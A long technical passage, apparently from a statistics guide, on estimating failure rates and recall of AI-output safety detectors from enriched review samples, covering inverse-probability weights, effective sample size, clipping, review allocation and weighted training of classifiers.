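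*Privacy filters* usually follow a fixed rule, such as removing every transcript with medical details. Those transcripts then have no chance of review, so weighting can't correct for their absence. The developer can estimate the failure rate for the remaining traffic and report how much traffic the filter removes. Measuring that amount requires running the filter on all traffic, or at least counting the drawn transcripts it removed and weighting the count.

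*Reviewer limits* are the riskiest of the three. If reviewers have time for only 6,000 of the 9,892 audited transcripts and read them in random order, each transcript's selection probability is 0.01 × 6,000/9,892 and its weight is about 165. But reviewers may start with the highest scores or put off the long transcripts. The transcripts they don't reach then differ from the ones they read, and those at the bottom of a sorted queue had no chance of being read. Shuffling the audit queue before anyone opens it is easy and makes the cutoff random.

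### Checking that the weights add up

Since each weight is the number of outputs that a reviewed one stands for, the weights should add up to the total traffic. In the running example, the 10,790 flagged transcripts each have a weight of 1 and the 9,892 audited ones each have a weight of 100, which gives 999,990. The sum is ten short because 1% of 989,210 is 9,892.1, which was rounded down to 9,892. If the developer selects each unflagged transcript by its own random number, the size of the audit varies, and the sum will fall between about 980,000 and 1,020,000 in 95% of draws.

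A larger gap means something is wrong with the log. If reviewers stopped after 6,000 audited transcripts and nobody adjusted the weights, the sum would be 610,790. If the log gave the audit rate as 2% when it was 1%, the sum would be 505,390. The check works best when run separately for each day, detector version and group, since an excess in one can cancel out a shortfall in another.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, call verifying the logged probabilities one of the most critical steps, because even a small error in a probability near zero causes a large error in the estimate. They describe two tests. One compares the number of times a choice occurred with the number expected from the logged probabilities, so here the size of the audit should be close to 9,892. The other gives each case $1/p$ if the system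 selected it and $1/(1-p)$ if it did not, and checks that the average is close to 2. For the unflagged transcripts, 9,892 × 100 plus 979,318/0.99, divided by 989,210, is 2.00. They also recommend logging the random seed, which allows a complete replay of the draw and so can catch errors that the two simpler tests miss.

The average weight can fall below its expected value of 1 even when the log is correct, because a sample usually contains too few of the rare cases with very large weights. Lefortier and colleagues applied a similar check to Criteo's data. For a rule that picks products at random, the average weight was 0.98 for banners with one product and 0.93 for banners with two, both further below 1 than their margin of error allowed. The shortfall grew as the rule under test moved from Criteo's own towards purely random choice, and they warn against relying on a single estimate.

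A correct sum also does not prove that the weights are right. If a privacy filter removes one of the two audited failures, the sum falls by only 100 out of nearly a million, which nobody would notice, but estimated recall rises from 80% to 89%. The check can detect lost traffic, but losing a few failures can distort estimated recall as much.

### Can estimated probabilities be better than true ones?

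A well-known objection to recording selection probabilities is based on a 2003 proof by Hirano, Imbens and Ridder. They showed that, with enough data, weighting by estimated probabilities can be more precise than weighting by the true ones.

Suppose a developer reviews a random 1% of all traffic in the shell-access example, where 50,000 transcripts with shell access contain 600 failures. The sample should include 500 of these transcripts, but by chance it includes 550. At the usual failure rate, they contain 6.6 failures. Weighting these by 100, the inverse of the true 1% probability, gives an estimate of 660 failures. The developer actually drew 550 of the 50,000 shell-access transcripts, or 1.1%. Weighting by that estimated probability instead gives 600, because it corrects for the 50 extra transcripts drawn by chance.

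The objection is correct, but it doesn't support keeping fewer records. The analyst needs to know which features influenced the selection and that there were 50,000 transcripts with shell access, including those nobody reviewed. A developer who has both the stored probabilities and the counts can adjust the probabilities to match the counts.

The gain is also tiny when failures are rare. With true weights, the standard error of the estimated number of failures in this example is about 315, and adjusting for shell access reduces it to about 313. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from which failures happen to enter the sample, and shell access is a weak predictor of whether a transcript is one of the 600 failures or one of the 49,400 sound transcripts. The adjustment would help more with quantities that don't depend on rare transcripts, such as average transcript length.

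### When nobody logged the probability

Some developers will already have a reviewed set but no recorded selection probabilities. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, study the case in which the analyst has both the labelled sample and the larger unlabelled pool it came from. The simplest estimate of the selection probability for features $x$ is $m_x/n_x$, the number of cases with those features in the sample divided by the number in the pool. If features rarely repeat exactly, the analyst can group similar cases first. In the running example, if the pool has stored flags, the estimates are 10,790/10,790 for flagged transcripts and 9,892/989,210 for the rest, which recovers the original rates. The method requires that every case had some chance of selection and that, given the features, selection did not depend on the label.

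Cortes and colleagues also ask how much errors in the weights matter for training. For a family of methods that includes support vector regression, they prove that the loss on any example changes by at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2\kappa^2}{2\lambda}\; d$$

where $d$ is the total difference between the two sets of weights after scaling each to add up to 1, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on complicated models, and $\sigma$ and $\kappa$ are constants that depend on the loss and the method. If the analyst in the running example mistakes the audit rate for 2%, $d$ is only about 0.02, on a scale that runs to 2. Yet the same mistake raises estimated recall from 80% to 89%. An error that training would tolerate can still ruin a measurement.

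*Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (2010) uses about a month of an advertising company's logs, which had no recorded probabilities. The company may not have randomised at all. Strehl, Langford and Kakade observe that a deterministic rule that changes over time can be treated as a random one. If the company always showed ad A on a page on Monday and ad B on Tuesday, then over the two days each ad had a 50% chance of being shown. A detector's threshold may also have changed over time. If it was 0.5 for half the month and 0.4 for the other half, a transcript that scored 0.45 had a 50% chance of being flagged.

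This works only if the traffic was alike in both periods. In the paper's example of how it fails, ad A runs out of budget after the first day, and the company shows only ad B on the second. The estimated probability of showing B is one half, but on the second day the true probability was 1, so an evaluation on that day's data overstates the value of the company's rule by a factor of two. Developers often change a threshold because the traffic has changed, so the assumption is hard to defend for a review queue.

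A *doubly robust* estimate gives the analyst two chances to be right. It adds up a predicted chance of failure $\hat{m}(x_i)$ for every transcript, reviewed or not, and then corrects the total with the weighted errors on the reviewed ones:

$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{m}(x_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{s_i\,\big(y_i - \hat{m}(x_i)\big)}{\hat{p}(x_i)}$$

In the running example, we assume the predictions for the flagged transcripts are correct. For the unflagged ones, the prediction is either correct (0.02%) or five times the correct value (0.1%), and the estimated audit rate is either correct (1%) or twice the correct value (2%).

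| Estimated number of failures | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct audit rate | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong audit rate | 1,000 | 1,395 |

With wrong predictions, the first sum is 1,789. The audited transcripts contain two failures, while the predictions imply about 9.9. Multiplying that difference by 100 removes the surplus of 789. With a weight of 50, the correction is half as large as it should be.

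Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend the method to the harder case where a model moves to a new population and the old population is selectively labeled. Their estimator adds a factor to account for the difference between the populations. Its bias depends on products of the errors in its parts, so each part can be fairly imprecise. They tested it on intensive-care records from American hospitals, simulating the outcomes so they knew the true values. It was the least biased of four methods in the three hospitals whose patients differed from those in the training data.

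None of this helps if selection depended on something that nobody recorded. In the earlier example with account history, an analyst who has only the text predicts a failure rate of 46% from the reviewed transcripts and estimates a review rate of 10.9%. Both are wrong because the analyst lacks the account history. The prediction errors on the reviewed transcripts average zero, so the correction is zero too, and the doubly robust estimate is 460 failures when the true number is 59. In simulations by Ulichney and Coston, every method became more biased as a hidden variable gained more influence on both the labelling and the outcome. Their own method was among the best when that influence was mild or moderate, but it also degraded when the influence was stronger.

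A developer who logged the probabilities can also use the formula, with the true $p_i$ in place of the estimate. If the predictions come from separate data, the result is right on average even when the predictions are poor. Good predictions make it more precise, but Saito and colleagues warn that bad ones can leave it with a larger error than plain weighting.

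## Large weights, effective sample size and clipping

Correct selection probabilities make an estimate right on average over many possible draws, but a developer gets only one. In the running example, the recall estimate depends on how many missed failures the audit finds, since each has a weight of 100. The number found has a mean of 2 and closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, unrelated events.

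| Missed failures found | Probability | Estimated total failures | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 800 | 100% |
| 1 | 27.1% | 900 | 89% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 1,000 | 80% |
| 3 | 18.0% | 1,100 | 73% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 1,200 | 67% |
| 5 or more | 5.3% | 1,300 or more | 62% or less |

A detector with a true recall of 80% is therefore about as likely to have an estimated recall of 100% as one of two-thirds or less. The estimate can fall from 89% one month to 73% the next just because the audit found three failures instead of one.

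### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision as the weighted ones. *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide to weighted samples in gravitational-wave astronomy, credits the idea to a 1965 work by the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Kish's formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

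With equal weights it gives the actual number of examples. If one weight dwarfs all the others, it gives a number close to 1.

The 20,682 reviewed transcripts have weights that add up to 999,990 and squared weights that add up to 98,930,790, so their effective sample size is about 10,100. That is close to the size of the audit, which supplies 99% of the total weight. *MDRefine* (2024), which describes software for refining molecular simulations, gives the general rule that if a few heavy weights make up nearly all of the total, the effective sample size is about the number of heavy weights.

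The 802 failures have weights that sum to 1,000 and squared weights that sum to 20,800, so their effective sample size is only about 48 (1,000² / 20,800). The precision of a recall estimate depends on this number because recall is the share of failures that the detector catches. The 19,880 sound transcripts don't enter the calculation, so reading more of them doesn't help measure recall.

Kish's effective sample size of 48 is still too optimistic. *balance* (2023), a paper about a Python package for weighting survey data, notes that Kish's formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. Here the weight depends entirely on the outcome, since every failure the detector missed has a weight of 100 and every failure it caught has a weight of 1. The standard error of recall is about 11.3 percentage points, which is what a random sample of 13 failures would give. A random sample of 48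 would give 5.8 points.

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the formula's derivation and show which step removes the outcome. If the weights are scaled to average 1, the formula equals $n/(1 + \text{Var}(w))$, which depends only on the weights. It therefore gives the same value for a quantity the weighted sample estimates well and one it estimates very badly. Elvira et al. also object that the formula never gives less than 1, even when the true variance is infinite.

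In a detector audit, the formula gives the largest effective sample size when the estimate overstates the detector's recall the most. If the audit finds no missed failures, all 800 known failures have a weight of 1 and the effective sample size is 800. It drops to 75 if the audit finds one missed failure and to 39 if it finds three. A developer should compute the standard error for the quantity of interest and also report how many failures carry the large weights.

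### When one failure carries the estimate

The running example has only two weights, and the developer chose both. Weights can be far more extreme when they come from comparing a target model with an amplified one, as in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. The paper checks its weighted estimates against direct counts, including on twelve targets that involve writing whole functions.

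One task was to write a function that converts a data file from one format to another without running malicious code hidden in it. In the direct count, five of 50,000 outputs failed. The weighted estimate from 1,024 amplified outputs was 11 times the directly counted rate, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 52 times that rate, because a rare failure appeared once and accounted for most of the estimate.

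For a fine-tuned model writing an encryption function, the weighted estimate was 1.3% of the direct count. Its interval was narrow, from 0.8% to 2% of the direct count, and even the upper end was too low by a factor of 50. None of the failing programs in the direct count had appeared in the amplified batch. The interval came from resampling that batch, so it didn't reflect kinds of failure that the batch didn't contain.

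In a separate experiment, a single output supplied 99.1% of one estimate. At a slightly stronger amplification, the new batch didn't include that output, and the estimate was 283 times too low. The median error over all 35 targets was still a factor of 1.33, so a good median can hide a large miss. But at the amplification the method normally picks, all 35 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts, and where the amplified model produced nearly all of the target's failing programs, weighting gave the closest estimates. The experiment used one run per setting, so it shows that such misses happen but not how often.

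### Clipping

Clipping caps every weight at a maximum $c$, so that no single example can dominate. On average, a failure with selection probability $p$ contributes $\min(1, cp)$ to the total instead of 1. With a cap of 20, each of the 200 missed failures contributes 0.2, and the expected total is 840 instead of 1,000.

If the audit finds two failures, estimated recall is 800 out of 840, or 95%. The estimate is now very stable. It would be 100% if the audit found no failures and 91% if it found four. But the audit would have to find ten to bring the estimate down to the true 80%, and the chance of that is less than one in 20,000.

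For the total number of failures, a cap can reduce the typical error, measured here as the root of the average squared error.

| Cap | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (weight 100) | 1,000 | 141 | 141 |
| 67 | 934 | 94 | 115 |
| 20 | 840 | 28 | 162 |
| 1 (no correction) | 802 | 1 | 198 |

The best cap is about 67, but finding it required knowing that the detector missed 200 failures, which is the number the audit is meant to estimate. If the detector had missed 600, a cap of 67 would give a typical error of 257, compared with 244 with no cap. Clipping biases the estimate downward, and this bias grows in proportion to the number of missed failures.

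Clipping would not have solved the problems in the fine-tuning experiments either. It would have reduced the estimate that was 11 times too high, but it could only have lowered the estimates that were too low.

A weight cap chosen in advance can be reasonable for another purpose, such as keeping a training run stable, which the next section covers. For a published recall figure, it is better to leave the weights uncapped and report a wide interval than to report a more stable but biased estimate.

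### Self-normalised and smoothed weights

*Self-normalised* weights are weights divided by their own sum. This gives the ratio form from the first section, which adds a little bias but reduces variance. Elvira and colleagues warn that the bias may not be negligible in a small sample, and the recall estimate depends on only about two finds. Averaged over all possible outcomes, estimated recall is 81.5%, which is 1.5 points too high, but this bias is small compared with the standard error of 11 points.

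Combining normalisation with clipping is much worse. With a cap of 20, the weights add up to 208,630 instead of a million, so the estimated failure rate is 840 out of 208,630, or 0.40%, compared with a true rate of 0.1%. Dividing the same 840 by the known total of 1,000,000 would give 0.084%. The cap shrinks the weight of sound unflagged transcripts as well as failed ones, so the flagged group, where 7.4% are failures, makes up 5.2% of the weighted sample instead of 1.1%.

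Smoothing, a gentler form of clipping, reduces the largest weights without setting them all to one value. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) fits a curve to the largest weights and replaces each one with the curve's value at its rank. The paper found that estimates of error and effective sample size were more accurate with smoothed weights than with plain or truncated ones. According to the paper, the effective sample size is probably unreliable if the fitted tail index, which measures how heavy the tail of large weights is, exceeds one half.

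Smoothing does nothing for the running example, because 9,892 weights are tied at 100 and there is no tail to fit. It is more relevant to systems like Stripe's, where a few charges have weights in the thousands, but it adds some bias there because it replaces weights that are known to be right with modelled ones.

### Allocating reviews by expected variance

All of these adjustments happen after the reviewers have finished. A developer can gain more by changing which transcripts they read. The classical rule, *Neyman allocation*, divides $n$ reviews among groups according to

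$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h S_h}{\sum_j N_j S_j}$$

where $N_h$ is the size of group $h$ and $S_h$ is the standard deviation of the labels in it. For a group with failure rate $q$, $S_h$ is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. This is 0.262 for flagged transcripts and 0.0142 for unflagged ones. The unflagged group has far less variation per transcript but is 92 times as large, so it should get 83% of the reviews. To estimate recall instead of the failure rate, the rule uses the spread of each transcript's effect on recall, and the unflagged share rises to 95%.

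The table compares four ways of spending 20,682 reviews.

| Design | Flagged read | Unflagged read | Failures found (expected) | Standard error, total failures | Standard error, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 223 | 20,459 | 21 | 218 | 8.7 points |
| Running example | 10,790 | 9,892 | 802 | 141 | 11.3 points |
| Best for the failure rate | 3,461 | 17,221 | 260 | 113 | 8.5 points |
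| Best for recall | 990 | 19,692 | 77 | 131 | 8.1 points |

The running example's design finds the most failures but is the worst of the four for estimating recall. Even a plain random sample does better, because it covers twice as many unflagged transcripts and so should find four missed failures instead of two. Reading every flagged transcript removes all uncertainty about the flagged group, but that group contributed little to the uncertainty about recall.

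The running example's design can still make sense, because a developer who wants examples to study or train on may well prefer 802 failures to 77. But a set rich in failures isn't necessarily good for measuring recall. None of the designs measures recall well, and halving the 8.1 points would take roughly four times as many reviews.

The developer has to guess $S_h$ before reading any transcripts, but a rough guess from earlier audits is enough. Suppose it believes that 0.002% of unflagged transcripts are failures, a tenth of the true rate. The rule for the failure rate would then assign 12,618 reviews to the unflagged group instead of 17,221, and the standard error would be 125 instead of 113. The square root in $S_h$ reduces the effect of this mistake. But if the guess is zero, the rule assigns the group no reviews, and no correction can make up for that.

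### A floor on selection probabilities

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed guarding against large weights by drawing part of the sample from the target distribution itself. If a share $\delta$ of the reviews is spread evenly over all $N$ outputs, every output has a selection probability of at least about $\delta n/N$, so no weight can exceed about $N/(\delta n)$. The largest possible weight is about 484 if a tenth of the 20,682 reviews are spread evenly, and about 97 if half are. Pinterest's small constant, added to every item's score, works in a similar way.

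The floor should be set for the worst case. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns that weighted sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. The variance is large when some failures have a tiny chance of selection, and those are likely to be the ones the detector's designers didn't anticipate.

Scores can help above the floor. Suppose a second detector ranks the unflagged transcripts, and its 10,000 most suspicious ones contain 100 of the 200 missed failures. Neyman allocation would assign 904 of the 9,892 audit reviews to these 10,000 transcripts and 8,988 to the rest. The audit should then find about ten missed failures instead of two, but the standard error of the failure count falls only from 141 to 109. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the other 100 missed failures, which are spread over 979,210 transcripts. The audit should find about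 one of them, with a weight of 109, and about nine from the suspicious group, each with a weight of 11.

### Stratified importance sampling

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide the traffic into groups, such as by model version and predicted class, and give each group labels in proportion to its size. Within each group, they sample by a score, such as the classifier's uncertainty, raised to a power that controls how sharply the sample concentrates on high scores. They then weight each labeled example by the inverse of its sampling probability.

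They tested the method by repeated simulation on six fully labelled datasets. The one closest to a rare-failure problem has 342,035 industrial classifications and an error rate of 0.44%. The table gives the method's efficiency with standard errors. Efficiency is the squared error of a random sample divided by the method's squared error at the same number of labels.

| Labels | Groups only | Scores only | Groups and scores |
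|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.57 ± 0.17 | 4.18 ± 1.04 | 6.32 ± 0.46 |
| 2,500 | 2.43 ± 0.15 | 4.86 ± 0.53 | 4.53 ± 0.92 |

At 500 labels, the combined method was about as accurate as a random sample of 3,160. At 2,500 labels, it no longer had an advantage over using scores alone, and the difference was well within the margin of error. On a dataset of handwritten digits, scores alone were clearly better than the combined method at 80 labels, with an efficiency of 3.44 against 2.20. On a small breast cancer dataset, sampling by a poorly matched score had an efficiency of 0.92, slightly worse than random sampling, and adding groups raised it to 1.65.

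Marsigli and Lopez de Haro explain the mixed results well. Fixed group sizes remove the random variation in how many labels each group gets, but they also prevent the score from sending more labels to the groups where errors are common. Their exact formula for this trade-off is less reliable because it treats a group's average weighted outcome as equal to its error rate, which is true only if the score already gives each group labels in proportion to its size.

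In the running example, proportional allocation between flagged and unflagged transcripts would have reviewers read only 223 flagged ones, no more than in a random sample. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro reject Neyman allocation because estimating the variance in each group would take many labels. This objection is fair for a first audit but weaker for a developer that audits every week.

### Automatic scores in human evaluation

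Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, separate the benefits of using a score to form groups, to correct the estimate, and to decide how many labels each group gets. They used three collections of human preferences between model responses, and 19 question-answering systems whose answers humans had checked against the cited evidence. Because all the human labels already existed, they could reveal only the labels each method selected and compare its estimate with the result from all the labels. The main comparisons used a quarter of the labels.

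Most of the benefit came from the simplest use of the scores, which was to sort items into ten score groups, label the same share of each, and average the human labels. In the preference data, skipping the score groups raised the squared error by 7% to 62%. Once the groups were in place, even the best possible linear adjustment using the scores, worked out from all the labels in hindsight, reduced the error by only 1.00% to 5.27%. The adjustment helped more with coarser groups, because grouping and adjustment use much of the same information.

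Uneven allocation had larger effects in both directions. Liu and colleagues used the automatic judge's own uncertainty to predict $S_h$ and allocated labels accordingly. Across the 19 systems, the change in squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge was almost certain that the answers in its top group were supported, so the rule cut that group from 25 labels to 5, but humans found that only 77% of those answers were supported. Making the judge's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 configurations, and making them less extreme reduced it in 20.

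These outcomes are far more common than one in a thousand, so the sizes of the gains don't transfer to rare failures. Confident scores are still dangerous when failures are rare, because the same rule would audit very few cases in a detector's blind spot if the detector scored them near zero.

Using some labels for a pilot to learn where humans and the judge disagree did not reliably solve this. Liu and colleagues used about a fifth of their label budget this way. When they pooled the pilot labels with the later ones, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time, because the pilot's results had influenced how many more labels each group received. Averaging the learned allocation with the score-based one reduced the error for 17 of the 19 systems, but the intervals still contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. A developer that sets this week's allocation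 from last week's audit avoids this problem as long as it estimates each week separately.

### Keeping the cases that matter at weight one

A developer who already has labels can avoid large weights on failures. Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026), in *AMLworld-Compact*, built a small test set from synthetic bank transactions, a few of which are money laundering. The two full test sets have over a million transactions each, so running a language model on every one is expensive. They kept every illicit transaction and every legitimate one that a group of trained classifiers had scored high, since those legitimate ones are the likely false alarms. All of these have a weight of 1. They divided the remaining legitimate transactions into three groups by difficulty and drew a random sample from each.

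| | Higher illicit rate | Lower illicit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 1,015,669 | 1,384,810 |
| Illicit, all kept | 1,251 | 756 |
| Likely false alarms, all kept | 363 | 269 |
| Random sample of the rest | 2,139 | 1,243 |
| Total kept | 3,753 | 2,268 |
| Reduction | 271 times | 611 times |

Recall is exact with this design because the sample includes every illicit transaction. Precision is uncertain because each sampled legitimate transaction stands for about 470 others in the first set and about 1,100 in the second.

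To test the method fairly, Nitarach and colleagues used one type of classifier to choose the likely false alarms and a different type as the detector under evaluation, then repeated the draw 500 times. The typical error in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 0.00 to 2.58 percentage points, compared with 4.44 to 7.41 when they drew the same number of legitimate transactions uniformly at random.

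The average 95% interval was still 27 to 55 points wide. A detector with 711 correct catches and 127 false alarms, all among the fully kept cases, has a precision of 85%. If it also flags one of the sampled transactions in the first set, that flag counts as about 470 false alarms and precision drops to 54%. Even if it flags none of the 713 sampled from one difficulty group, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1,400 false alarms in that group. The point estimates were accurate because the two types of classifier made similar false alarms. A detector that works differently might raise most of its false alarms where only a small fraction of transactions was sampled.

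The unweighted results would have been badly misleading, because flagging every transaction gives a precision of 33.3% on the first small set but 0.123% after weighting. Seven language models had weighted precision between 0.94 and 1.03 times that weighted baseline, so they were about as precise as flagging everything. The prompts may partly explain this, since they didn't specify which transaction the model should judge.

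The method reduces model calls but not human reviews, because it requires the label of every transaction before it selects any. A developer could use it to test new detectors on a large reviewed archive. If that archive is enriched, the developer has to multiply each weight from this method by the transcript's original inverse-probability weight, and the missed failures will still have a weight of 100.

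## Weighted training of large models on enriched data

Developers train on enriched data for two reasons. Some want to train on more examples of rare failures but still have the model learn how likely each output is to fail in deployment. Others want to penalize missed failures more than false alarms. Only the first aim requires weights that undo the sampling.

### Correction weights and cost weights

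A *correction weight* corrects for unequal sampling rates. In the running example it is 1 for a flagged transcript and 100 for an audited one. A *cost weight* reflects how bad an error would be, regardless of how the transcript was sampled. If a missed failure is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, every failure gets a cost weight of 50. A developer who wants both multiplies them, so an audited failure gets 5,000 and an audited sound transcript gets 100.

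Cost weights are meant to distort predicted probabilities. With a cost weight of 50, a transcript with a 2% chance of failure gets a predicted probability of about 50%. In principle, the developer can get the same verdicts by training with correction weights alone and flagging every transcript with a predicted probability above 1/51, or about 2%. This is usually better, because the probabilities still estimate the actual chance of failure and a change of policy needs only a new threshold.

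The two kinds of weight are easy to confuse because class imbalance prompts both. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes classifiers that score web text for harm from 0 to 5. Most text scores 0, so the developers multiply the loss on everything else by a chosen factor. They favour values that raise recall, to remove as much unsafe text as possible before pretraining. This factor is a cost weight, so the classifiers' scores will probably be too high.

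*Inference-Layer Security* (2026) describes a classifier for abusive traffic, where over 98% of the traffic is benign. Weights inversely proportional to class size left the benign class with almost no influence, which leads to false positives on any unusual behaviour. The paper instead uses the square roots of these weights and raises the benign weight to at least that of the heaviest abusive class. The resulting weights make training stable, but they match neither a sampling rate nor a stated cost, so the outputs need calibrating before anyone reads them as probabilities.

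### Why the expected gradient stays the same

At each training step, the program draws some examples, computes the gradient of their loss (the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest), and moves the network's parameters slightly the opposite way. With $N$ examples and a loss $f_i$ on example $i$, the aim is to move against the average gradient, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla f_i$.

Suppose the program draws example $i$ with probability $q_i$ and multiplies its loss by $1/(Nq_i)$. The expected gradient is then

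$$\sum_i q_i \cdot \frac{1}{N q_i}\,\nabla f_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla f_i$$

The $q_i$ cancels, as the selection probability does in Horvitz and Thompson's proof, so the developer can sample failures as often as they like without changing the average direction. If the training set is itself an enriched sample, the numerator must also include the example's correction weight.

The noise does change. The average squared length of the weighted gradient is

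$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \frac{\lVert \nabla f_i \rVert^2}{q_i}$$

and since the expected gradient is the same for every choice of $q_i$, a smaller value means a smaller variance. The minimum comes from drawing each example in proportion to the length of its gradient. Oversampling failures therefore reduces the noise only if their gradients are long enough.

Suppose the developer knows all 1,000,000 labels and fills half of every batch with failures. Each failure gets a weight of 0.002 and each sound transcript 1.998, the same class weights as for the balanced sample. The table gives the average squared length, assuming every sound transcript's gradient has length 1.

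| Length of a failure's gradient | Random batches | Half failures | Best mix | Share of failures in the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.02 | 1% |
| 100 | 11 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 9% |
| 999 | 999 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 50% |

Half-and-half batches beat random ones only when a failure's gradient is more than about 32 times as long as a sound transcript's. The last row roughly matches the start of training for a logistic regression that gives every transcript a 0.1% chance of failure. The gradient for each transcript is proportional to the gap between prediction and label, which is 0.999 for a failure and 0.001 for a sound transcript. The ratio changes as the classifier learns, so the best mix changes too.

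The identity also holds only for the gradient, and many optimisers don't take steps proportional to the gradient. Adam, a common choice for language models, divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a weight of 100 doesn't produce a step 100 times as long. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026), which chooses weights for fine-tuning examples, found that reweighting based on raw gradients was counterproductive but became useful once the method accounted for the optimiser's rescaling.

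### When the weights stop mattering

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weights matter for networks large enough to fit every training example. They trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of one class to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), Byrd and Lipton found no clear relation between the weights and the number of images classified as dogs. Flipping 5% of the training labels did not change this result.

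They also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. The effect of the weights faded in this task too, but the most extreme weightings took over 100 epochs to settle, and people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

One of their experiments resembles the situation of a developer with enriched data. They removed part of one class and weighted the loss to compensate, but the network's predictions still followed the proportions of the reduced set.

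A model that fits every example can reach this result because weights only settle trade-offs between errors, and it has no errors left to trade. With a squared loss, a perfect fit has a loss of zero, and 100 times zero is still zero. The logistic loss never quite reaches zero, but it shrinks in the same way. If $m$ is the log-odds that the network gives to the correct label, the loss on a well-classified example is about $e^{-m}$, and

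$$100\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-4.6)}$$

So a weight of 100 is equivalent to 4.6 units of log-odds. That matters when $m$ is 5 but hardly matters when $m$ is 500, and $m$ keeps growing with further training once every example is classified correctly.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that when a linear model can separate the classes, training converges to the boundary with the widest margin whatever the weights are, and the weights only change the speed. Where the classes overlap, the weights do determine where the boundary goes. For nonlinear networks, they proved that the margin is also independent of the weights as the penalty on large parameters shrinks to zero. Their experiments used a network with five hidden units, so the evidence that this applies to large models comes from the proofs and from Byrd and Lipton's results.

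A year later, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, studied weights that change during training, including methods that keep raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. They proved that, for linear models and very wide networks with a squared loss, weighted and unweighted training from the same starting point lead to nearly the same predictions. As an illustration, they trained a linear model on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and all the methods converged to the same parameters. The proofs assume very long training and networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models. Practical networks may not behave this way.

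*L2 regularisation*, a penalty on large parameters, restores some of the effect of weighting because it stops the log-odds from growing without limit, so a difference of 4.6 units still matters. Early stopping works for the same reason. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, doesn't penalise large parameters, and Byrd and Lipton found that it did not restore the effect. Zhai and colleagues proved that the L2 penalty has to be strong enough to make the fit to the training data noticeably worse. In their six-image test, a penalty of 0.1 did not change where the methods ended up, but a penalty of 10 did. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found that L2 regularisation helped only when the training classes were balanced. A set of 802 failures and 19,880 sound transcripts is far from balanced.

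The correct weight is 100 because the audit rate was 1%, but, as Byrd and Lipton pointed out, the strength of the correction in the finished model depends on the penalty and the stopping time, which have nothing to do with the audit. The problem is mild if selection depended only on features the model receives, since a good learner of $P(y \mid x)$ then needs no weights. It is serious after selection by label, or when the detector used account history that the model doesn't get.

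### Language models and safety classifiers since 2025

Large models are usually fine-tuned only briefly. *TWGuard*, the safety classifier for Taiwanese users, was trained for about one epoch. Judging by the BERT result, weights probably still have some effect after so little training, but the recent studies mostly compare training recipes and don't test whether a correction weight works.

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five classifiers to detect harmful responses, which made up about 3.7% of 41,944 prompt-response pairs. For each classifier they tried six ways of handling the imbalance and kept the one with the highest recall on validation data, using F1 to break near-ties. The last column gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall.

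| Classifier | Strategy chosen | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Weighted loss | 0.885 |
| LAYA | Focal loss | 0.706 |
| WildGuard | Oversampling | 0.685 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | No adjustment | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | Oversampling | 0.646 |

No strategy was consistently best, and plain training was best once. The table doesn't isolate how much the weighted loss contributed to Llama Guard's lead, because the classifiers also differ in size and design. Choosing by recall also treats missed positives as worse than false alarms. The 3.7% figure is not a deployment rate, since about half of the prompts came from collections of malicious ones. Llama Guard's precision of 75% applies to that mix and would probably be lower in ordinary traffic.

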